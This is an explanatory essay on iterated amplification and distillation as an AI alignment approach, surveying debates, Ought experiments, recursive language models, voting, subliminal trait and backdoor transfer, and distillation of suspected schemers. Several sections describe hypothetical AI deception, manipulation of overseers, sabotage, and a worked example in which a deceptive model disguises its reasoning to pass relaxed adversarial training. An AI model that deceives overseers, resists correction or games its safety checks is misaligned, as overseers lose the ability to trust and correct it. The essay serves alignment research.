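Hessian-free optimization finds an approximate solution without writing out the table. It relies on the fact that multiplying H by any direction v takes only two gradients, one at the current weights w and one a small distance ε away:

H v ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε

A standard procedure then combines a series of these products into a good estimate of d.

Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization was already out of date. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would teach it to someone without calculus. Acceleration can explain second derivatives, but he doubted that anything similar would let a person use Hessian-free optimization in a design, or that someone who didn't know calculus would ever think of the method. The workers could leave notes for their successors, but any worker who needed two days of study would run out of time. They might still succeed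 by jointly running a clever program that none of them understood, as an immortal dog might if trained to operate a computer, but then they could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

The lives have to be short because distillation needs many examples of the group's work, and people can't supply enough if each example takes a month. Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood it, the realistic plan started with agents less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

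He also thought the comparison with AlphaGo hid the difficulty. A network might choose better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, and continue from there. This would save time, but the pair would still stop improving at the same point, because they get no outside information about who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time.

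### Christiano's narrower claim

Christiano thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He did not claim that combining aligned agents always produces an aligned system.

Christiano accepted that aligned agents could introduce it by mistake. If they searched for whatever earned their approval, the search might find ways to manipulate them, and the developer would be "back to square one". The group therefore has to solve hard problems without such searches. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be divided up in this way. He wanted to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments. Inventing new algorithms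 was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought experiments could cover tasks that looked even harder to him.

This reply explains how a group could go wrong, but not how its members could notice. Christiano gave an example in which every step looks innocent. One member asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together they have built an ambitious optimizer, which may resist correction if the description is slightly wrong. Christiano concluded that members need to be sensible and also to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble, which he considered an open theoretical problem.

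In a large group, the ideas and habits that spread best among members may not be the most helpful. He was less worried about this danger and thought the measures that protect individual members would probably protect the group from it too.

### Armstrong's criticisms

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that "preserving alignment" is not a well-defined goal, because nearly every system is aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round of IDA gives the new assistant larger tasks and more options, and the previous assistant's good behaviour on smaller tasks doesn't show how the new one will use those options.

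Armstrong also doubted that a helper can tell whether its own small task is harmless. For example, someone driving a client to an important meeting might have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the answer depends on whether it is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, and listing every possible trade-off in advance would be about as hard as solving alignment.

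In later rounds, H would depend on her helpers to summarise the facts and predict the results of each plan. Armstrong compared her to a king with all-seeing ministers. The helpers could lead her to almost any decision by choosing which true facts to mention. They wouldn't need to conspire, because a bias they all shared would have the same effect.

H's habits could make this worse. If she asks many copies for a plan and stops at the first one she likes, distillation trains the next assistant to produce plans that please her quickly. After a few more rounds, the assistant may be an expert manipulator. If she also checks for signs of manipulation, she favours plans that show none, and a dishonest helper may find such plans easier to produce than an honest one does. H could even cause the problem deliberately. If she distrusts the people who will oversee later rounds, she might tell her helpers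 to find ways to influence them.

Wei Dai answered that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's hopes for IDA. A corrigible assistant tries to help its user and keep her in control, instead of pursuing a fixed idea of what she values. A small error in learning to be corrigible seems less likely to give the assistant a reason to resist her than a small error in its picture of her values. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes the further hope that a partly corrigible assistant will become more corrigible as it improves. Dai warned that this tolerance for error might be illusory, and that the approach fails if H herself is not trying to be corrigible.

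Corrigibility partly solves the pigeon problem, since a helper that lacks context can ask for it. It helps less with the problem of the pleasing plan, because H tends to stop at the first plan she likes, which rewards manipulation even if every helper starts out meaning well.

Armstrong agreed that a limited version of IDA could be useful. He thought a person working with copies of A[10] might be better than today's researchers at figuring out what humans value, and could use the answer to build a safe system by other means. He objected to treating IDA as a way to avoid figuring out what humans value.

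### Lapses and attacks

Even if every member is corrigible nearly all the time, a large group has many chances to go wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 helpers has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving badly, and one bad helper can ruin the result. The group then fails about once in a thousand jobs. Christiano proposes reliability amplification, in which several copies do the same work and compare the results. If three copies vote and their lapses are independent, the chance that at least two go wrong is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. The whole group then fails about three times in a billion jobs, but each job takes three times as much work.

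Voting among copies can't help with an input that affects every copy the same way. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives the example of Kim, who never steals for fun unless Kim's crush suggests it. If the crush suggests stealing to every copy of Kim, they all vote to steal.

Christiano called such an input an attack, and he called combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them "security amplification". His proposal relies on the guess that an attack has to be fairly complicated. A clever argument for sabotage has to be fairly long, so if the group splits everything into small questions, no member reads the whole argument. Suppose someone asks a group with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. Some material online might corrupt anyone who read all of it, but the person at the top sees only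 the question and a few summaries, while those at the bottom each look up one fact and pass on the answer.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of the basic questions, which the group cannot split. If k₀ is below k_A, and every harder question splits into simpler ones, the group can keep splitting questions until each piece is too simple to be an attack. Only an attack more complex than k_A could then work on the group as a whole. Building groups out of groups should keep raising this limit until attacks are too complex for anyone to find.

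Christiano sketched one way to measure complexity. Imagine a random process for making up questions, and let μ(Q) be the probability that it produces the question Q. The complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Half the time, the process makes up a large question and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ can come from any of the large questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

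μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · Σ μ(Qᵢ)

So Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum. For example, "When did this happen?" can be a subquestion of whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or of whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, "When did this happen?" is simpler than its source if it could equally well have come from more than 32 different questions. A subquestion that gives away its source may not be simpler. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

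He also estimated how much a developer could test. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million a year. If they looked for attacks deliberately, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. He therefore thought it feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming they do not, but would not have felt safe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. On his measure, these figures correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits, and he didn't know at what point between the two attacks would begin to appear.

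### What small questions leave out

Keeping questions small protects the members of the group, but the group also loses abilities that people can't explain. In Dai's example, someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one but can't describe how she does it as a series of steps. Christiano proposed splitting the task anyway, so that no translator sees the whole sentence. The translations get worse, and after enough splitting the group may no longer know French and may have to look words up in a dictionary.

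In effect, this replaces H with a much more limited overseer who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Enough copies of this overseer might still be able to work out anything a person could. If so, a very large table of stored answers, consulted enough times, would be sufficient for reasoning of any sophistication. The group would also have to learn from the outside world, since Christiano did not expect the basic answers to solve practical problems by themselves or after only a few rounds of amplification.

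IDA therefore needs questions small enough to be safe but large enough for hard thinking. No one has shown that any size of question meets both conditions. There may be no such size for Yudkowsky's workers, if even the smallest question that requires understanding calculus is too much for one of them.

The group also needs ascription universality, the property of being better informed than the assistant trained on its work. Christiano's formal version compares the group's beliefs with any beliefs that an observer could reasonably read into the assistant's behaviour. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the group's and E₂ for the assistant's. The group is better informed if, for any quantity X and almost any fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

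E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

For example, the group may think a supplier has a 20% chance of going bankrupt, while the assistant's orders suggest it puts the chance at 70%. If the group meets the condition, we should still put the chance at 20% after hearing both figures, because the group has already taken into account anything the assistant knows.

If training finds a program that predicts well by applying simple rules, such as one about how Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, the group can check the rules against past cases, see that they work, and draw the same conclusions. The group's task is much harder if the program gives true answers only to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its answers so far have all been true, so the group would have to discover the plan by looking inside the program.

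Limiting the size of questions makes universality harder to achieve. A person who sees only short questions can't use what she knows about long ones, so a group of such people may know less than she does. Christiano accepted this but hoped to show the group would still know enough for safety. He warned that it would be easy to assume the answer while trying to prove it, and he didn't think any of the designs he had considered were likely to be universal without further mechanisms.

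### Programming in relay and judging film reviews

The nonprofit research lab Ought used human volunteers to test whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into self-contained parts, an idea known as factored cognition. In late 2018, it had 103 programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require code. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then handed a shared document and a code editor to someone who had not seen the problem. A programmer from the group working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

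The players started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. Some newcomers faced ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Others made good progress because an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay involved 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody had time to find.

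The relay resembles the case of the one-day workers, and its result is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The players had little practice, only 25 of the problems had more than five players, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each supported by short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw a smaller claim and its quotations, while others saw the main claim and judged how likely it was if all the smaller ones were true. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

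Without supporting arguments, judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave 59% or 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought described the method as brittle.

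The judges made these errors because they did not see the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The rest of the review made this clear, though no short quotation did. Under one of the rules, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had missed that part of the claim had no support. These errors are small versions of Armstrong's pigeon problem, because each judge gave a sensible answer to a sensible question but lacked the context that would have changed it.

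### Recursive language models

Language models make it possible to run much larger groups. In *Recursive Language Models*, the main model directly sees only a long document's length and opening. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to a helper. The table gives scores on OOLONG, which requires a model to sort nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs, which requires it to compare nearly every pair. GPT-5's helpers were copies of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

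| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no helpers | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of helpers | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5 in charge, more levels helped, especially on pairs. Qwen3-Coder did worse with two or three levels than with one, because it often made mistakes in its code and each new level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It reports that the models sometimes overthought and made redundant calls to helpers, which slowed the work and spoiled the format of the answers. Amplification can therefore make a weak model perform worse, and IDA would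 begin with weak models.

How a problem is split also matters. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of problems alone, 50.6% with helpers, and 65.6% with helpers and hints from the researchers about how to split the problems. In mathematics, its score fell from 26.0% alone to 5.6% with helpers but no hints, and rose to 32.0% with both. In IDA, H would supply the knowledge of how to split problems.

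Breaking tasks into small questions can also help a system handle tasks unlike those it was trained on. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model read everything itself, it often earned higher rewards in training but did much worse on the longer tasks. When it could write code and call helpers, its scores on the long tasks stayed close to its training scores. Longer tasks required more calls to helpers, but each call still resembled those in training. A model trained to find texts with a similar writing style could use the same strategy to find similar mathematics problems.

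Security amplification depends on the same effect, since it aims to give members only the kinds of questions they handle well. But Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, and nobody had planted anything in the documents to turn the helpers against their user.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a theoretical reason why isolating helpers can be useful. A model that sees all earlier work can learn shortcuts from it. For example, if every training problem ended by adding zero, the model could learn to copy the previous result instead of doing the last sum. A helper that sees only its own question can't take this shortcut. Once both models had enough data, the isolated one had little advantage on problems like those in training, but it stayed accurate on longer problems where the other failed. The argument assumes that the right answer to each subquestion depends only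 on its wording, which is true of arithmetic but not of the pigeon or film activist examples.

### Agent teams and the proof checker

Writing a long mathematical proof would be a harder test of divided work than sorting a list. A supervisor could give each agent in a team one part of the proof, and a program called a proof checker could then verify the whole proof.

Success would be good evidence that one person can direct a team of AI agents through intellectual work too large for any of them alone. If the agents already knew a lot of mathematics, it would be weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's challenge, because his workers know only arithmetic and have to develop the missing concepts together.

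The proof checker would also remove the problem that trustworthy parts can combine into an untrustworthy whole. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it. If one agent proves A and another proves that A implies B, then B is true, whatever either agent knew or intended. Correctness passes from the parts of a proof to the whole, which is the property Yudkowsky said alignment lacks. The supervisor doesn't have to trust the agents or follow most of their reasoning, but she still has to check that the final statement, and the definitions and assumptions behind it, mean what she thinks they mean.

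A personal assistant's work has no such checker. If a group of copies plans a conference, every booking may look reasonable while the programme as a whole favours one sponsor, and the helper who booked the hotel has no reason to suspect anything. Under IDA, catching the bias depends on how H divided the job and combined the answers. The experiment on delegation described earlier, in which splitting a task helped people judge facts but not detect deception, suggests that H could miss it. Researchers could test this more directly by hiding such a bias in the overall plan, giving each member only a part, and measuring how often the group notices.

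## Distillation: what passes from the group to the trained assistant

Even if the group keeps its members' values, clients will deal with a model trained to imitate the group. That model learns from the group's questions and answers. It can copy mistakes in them, reach the same answers by other means, and pick up traits that nobody could find by reading the questions and answers.

### How the assistant's method can differ from the group's

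Christiano and colleagues described H's way of splitting questions as an artifact of training, which the finished assistant discards. The assistant trains on questions and their final answers, without the subquestions in between. The current assistant answers the subquestions directly, so nobody writes down the full chain of reasoning behind an answer.

The assistant's method can be very different from H's, as in the puzzle about eight people who change seats. To find where the person from seat 1 sits after 63 signals, H asks about 31 signals, then about another 31, and looks up one more move. Under the rule in that example, the person visits every seat once and is back in seat 1 after eight signals. The first 56 signals therefore bring the person back to seat 1, and the last seven leave them one move short of it, in seat 6. An assistant could learn to count in eights and get the right answer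 without considering 31 signals.

That shortcut works only for some rules. If every rule in training moved people round a single circle of eight, an assistant that always went one move back would match the group perfectly, but it would fail on a rule that moved five of the people in a circle of their own. H's splitting works for any rule, but the assistant doesn't use it, so a developer who had checked all of H's messages would not have checked the assistant's method. Christiano and colleagues drew their rules at random, which would expose this shortcut, but a developer can't draw a personal assistant's future requests at random in the same way.

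They considered this freedom important, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that a group whose every message is readable can produce an opaque assistant. A developer could train the assistant to write out H's subquestions too, but Yan and Hewitt's experiments suggest that its written reasoning might not reveal what drives its answers. She could also send a random sample of requests to the group and compare the group's answers with the assistant's, which would catch common differences but miss rare ones.

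### How errors build up

Suppose that basic answers are right 99% of the time, and that every harder answer needs two answers from the level below. If any mistake spoils the result and nothing corrects it, an answer after n doublings depends on 2ⁿ basic answers and is right with probability

0.99^(2ⁿ)

After six doublings this is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. Distillation can make it worse, because the assistant also makes mistakes when it imitates the group. If each round of distillation loses another 1%, the accuracy a(n) follows

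a(n + 1) = 0.99 · a(n)²

| Doublings | Basic answers needed | Accuracy | Accuracy if distillation also loses 1% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.3% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 72.5% | 53.1% |
| 6 | 64 | 52.6% | 27.9% |

These figures are pessimistic, since H will notice some mistakes. In the 2018 experiments, H answered with a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent, which kept some errors from spreading. The system also took its subanswers from a copy of the assistant whose weights were averaged over about 1,000 recent training steps. Early tests suggested this made training more stable than using the latest weights.

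Distillation can remove some errors. A cloned model learns how likely the group is to give each answer, so if the group's mistakes are scattered at random, the right answer remains the most probable. Choosing the most probable answer then works like a vote across many similar training examples. But if the group makes the same mistake consistently, the model will learn it as the right answer.

### Voting among copies

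Reliability amplification, Christiano's proposal for voting among copies, can also correct mistakes like these. If three copies are each right 99% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and 64 such answers are all right with probability 98%. Voting can also stop errors from growing between rounds. Suppose three separate teams answer each question in every round, the majority answer goes into the training data, and distillation still loses 1%. Accuracy then settles at about 98.8%. The extra computation doesn't multiply from round to round, because each round ends with a single fast model.

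Christiano discussed voting among copies of the assistant in *universality and security amplification* as a way to prevent rare lapses in alignment. Voting is harder for requests to an assistant than for arithmetic because a request can have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

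He therefore proposed that three copies discuss the problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. For a long project, they also need a shared plan, because choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. The discussion takes time that the copies could have spent working on the problem. The method also relies on the copies being about equally capable, since a much more capable bad copy could steer the vote towards mistakes the others can't see.

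Voting can be extremely effective when every question has one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system put the same question to GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the winner is right with probability

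1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. The model repeatedly got a few moves wrong, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. They also gave the model a correct strategy for the whole puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether it could carry out a plan.

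Shared errors limit how much voting can help. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but half of these errors affect all the copies at once. A vote of three is then right 99.5% of the time, and adding more copies can't improve on that. The chance of getting 64 answers right is 72%, down from 98% when the errors are independent. IDA is especially vulnerable to shared errors because its helpers are copies of one model and have the same blind spots.

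Using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

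### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also inherit traits that its training examples don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. She discards any reply that contains anything else and trains a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When she then asks the student for its favourite animal, it may say cats.

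Cloud and colleagues explained the effect for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose a small change d to the weights makes the teacher love cats. Let J be a table showing how much each weight affects each output on the number prompts, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by d shows whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

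dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the numbers. Training on the numbers therefore pulls the student towards the change that made the teacher love cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply.

Researchers have tested whether transfer requires a shared starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen. For example, Qwen named tigers in 8.4% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers, and in 2.6% afterwards. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student needs the same accidental connections between numbers and preferences as the teacher, and that it normally has them only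 if the two started out alike.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without a shared start, though it is usually much weaker. They used many versions of Pythia, a small open model, and compared each student with control students taught by a teacher with no added preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical increase in those students' preference.

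| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

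The method of distillation also affects what passes to the student. In another experiment, the students wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of small models, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. The researchers had removed references to the animal from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still included animal names. Leaving these names out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. A developer worried about hidden traits might therefore train on finished answers instead of full probabilities, although the student would learn more slowly.

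Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found it in Pythia even when they trained all the weights. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One group of Qwen students mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in at most 19.9% when they didn't.

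Checking for one particular trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that students can also pick up abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The same paper describes a possible defence, which is to hide from the student the few places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Most of the signal lies there, so hiding them mostly removes the effect, but the developer has to know which other traits to compare.

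IDA is likely to meet the conditions for strong transfer. The 2018 experiments trained one assistant continuously on answers it had helped to produce, and a developer working with language models would probably start every round from the same pretrained model. If A[3] had a slight bias towards one sponsor, A[4] might inherit it from conference plans that never mention the sponsor. H couldn't prevent this by reading the plans. Most of the experiments on transfer concern favourite animals, so they are weak evidence about how easily a more complicated aim would transfer.

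### Abilities that a student leaves behind

Starting the student from scratch can protect it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which Cloud co-wrote, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically.

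The bilingual model had kept its ability in Korean. When Lee and colleagues trained it and the oracle on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The two students behaved alike after distillation, so an overseer who looked only at their answers could not have known that one still had the hidden ability.

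A developer rarely has an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also used three standard methods that suppress an ability without erasing it. They distilled each suppressed model into a student with random weights. These students relearned the ability more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The results were weaker when the teacher was poor. One method left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was meant to retain, compared with 80% for the best method.

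Starting from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβN

In this formula, θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α removes the ability more thoroughly, but the damage takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method protected against relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computation. In a more realistic test, it made a 2-billion-parameter model slower to relearn dangerous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks. The model did 4.88% worse on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspected that they had trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its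 original training.

These results and the work on subliminal learning suggest that what a student inherits depends on its starting weights as well as its examples. Starting from fresh weights removes much of what the examples don't show, some of which may be valuable. For instance, H might refuse to help a client deceive a supplier, but a fresh student would have no reason to learn her refusal if no request in training raised the question.

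### Distilling a model that its developer doubts

IDA assumes that the teacher is trustworthy. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt considered what a developer could do with a powerful model that she suspects is seriously misaligned. She could take a weaker model that she trusts and train it to imitate the strong one on carefully chosen work, hoping to pass on the strong model's abilities without its bad aims.

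Distillation takes the least computation when a model gained its abilities through reinforcement learning. The developer can distill those abilities back into the base model, the version trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of trial and error to discover what works, whereas the base model only has to copy the result. Greenblatt expects this kind of distillation to keep taking much less computation than the reinforcement learning itself. He is less sure about abilities that come from the original training on text. For example, he doesn't know whether distillation from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computation.

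The developer also gains control over the examples. Suppose the strong model often cheated during reinforcement learning, and this taught it to scheme against her. She might have been unable to discard every attempt that included some cheating, because many of them also taught useful skills. Training would also have rewarded any cheating that got past her filter. Once the strong model exists, she can choose tasks where it behaves well, discard examples in which it still cheats, and train the student on the rest. The filter can be less reliable than before, because the student isn't earning rewards by getting cheating past it.

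Greenblatt describes several ways this could fail. The examples may contain misbehaviour too subtle to detect, such as sabotaged safety research, or a scheming model may have planted something in them. The examples may be individually harmless but together reveal enough about the strong model for the student to develop the same internal structure. Or the misalignment may have a cause that filtering can't remove. If training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, the student will become one too. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless.

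Subliminal learning makes the second failure more plausible, especially in the cheapest version of the proposal, where the strong model and the student come from the same base model. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. A student that starts from random weights should be safer, but the developer would then have to pay to teach it everything the base model had learned. Damaging the base model before distillation, as Lee and colleagues did with their suppressed models, might be a compromise.

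Training may also help to expose bad examples. At the start, the student is trustworthy but too weak to understand subtle sabotage. By the end, it may understand the sabotage but lie about it. Greenblatt hopes that in between it will understand the sabotage and still be honest. The developer could save the most suspicious examples until late in training, train the student to answer questions honestly, and keep asking it what is wrong with the work it is copying. If the student points to sabotage that people can then recognise for themselves, the developer has evidence that could convince sceptics. Greenblatt rates techniques of this kind as mildly to moderately promising.

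### Checking the model while it trains

Filtering can't rule out a planner that arises inside an imitator and gives perfect answers until it is deployed. Hubinger added two kinds of check to IDA to deal with this.

Under intermittent oversight, H and copies of the earlier model inspect the current one at intervals and search for inputs that make it misbehave. These overseers are always at least as capable as any group the model has learned to imitate, but hiding deception may still be easier than finding it. The timing of the checks matters because a model that becomes deceptive between checks can start to disguise its reasoning before the next one.

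Hubinger suggested checking for a simpler property, called myopia, that would rule out deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say, without considering the consequences. Deceiving an overseer brings a benefit only later, so a model that considers only its current answer has no reason to do it. The overseers would then need to understand how the model chooses its answers, but they wouldn't have to recognise every possible form of deception.

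Relaxed adversarial training makes the check part of the training. The model minimises

L = L_imitation + λ · P(catastrophe)

Here P(catastrophe) is the overseers' estimate of the chance that the model will act catastrophically, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The method is called "relaxed" because the overseers don't have to find an input that triggers the catastrophe. Every training step now pushes the model away from behavior that worries them.

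The model could learn to satisfy the overseers without becoming safe. Suppose λ is 1, and an honest model has an imitation loss of 1.00 and an estimated risk of 0.01, for a total of 1.01. A deceptive model imitates slightly better, with a loss of 0.98, but the overseers estimate its risk at 0.20, so its total is 1.18 and training selects the honest model. If the deceptive model disguised its reasoning well enough to lower that estimate to 0.01, its total would be 0.99, and training would select it instead.

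Relaxed adversarial training may need much more of the overseers' time, but the model is more likely to pass their checks because it is trained to pass them. With intermittent oversight, the developer may find that no model ever passes, because imitation alone doesn't produce models that the overseers can understand. She could combine the two by leaving some interpretability tools out of the loss and using them only for occasional checks. The model would then not be trained directly to fool those tools, but retraining after each failed check would still select for models that pass.

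## How much more capable than its overseer each new assistant can be

Checks like these work best when the overseers are at least as capable as the model they inspect. A developer who wants an assistant far more capable than any person has no such overseers at the start. She can try to keep each assistant only slightly more capable than its overseers, then use it to help oversee the next one.

### Carrying trust upward in small steps

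Christiano explained this idea in terms of IQ in a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky. Before anyone tries to build an aligned AI system with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Ordinary training changes a model's weights a little at a time, so its intelligence should rise almost continuously. The most capable system that people trust would then never be far behind the one they are training. The developer would have to keep the system aligned through each small increase, which seems easier than aligning an extremely powerful system all at once. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that an arbitrarily powerful system would be fatal to people who dealt with it directly. But he thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic because he gave too little weight to these small steps, though Christiano didn't think they made the problem easy.

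Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would reply that even if the first trusted assistant is not very bright, producing it takes a powerful learning process, because the process must find a model that predicts complicated human judgements. Such a process might already produce an internal planner with its own aims, and then the induction would have no sound first step. The participant also doubted that a chain of imitators could keep up with a competitor who built the most intelligent system directly.

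Christiano answered that the first assistant would be less capable than a person and similar to existing AI systems. He said that anyone who thought such systems couldn't take part in amplification should be able to name what the systems would fail to do. The participant suggested that the neural networks of the time would need attention, memory and planning before they could help much, and that the danger would come with those additions.

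Language models now have much of what those networks lacked, and experiments with recursive language models showed that copies of a model can usefully divide up work. This weakens the practical doubt about whether early systems could help. Hidden planners remain a concern because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule them out.

### Oversight as a game

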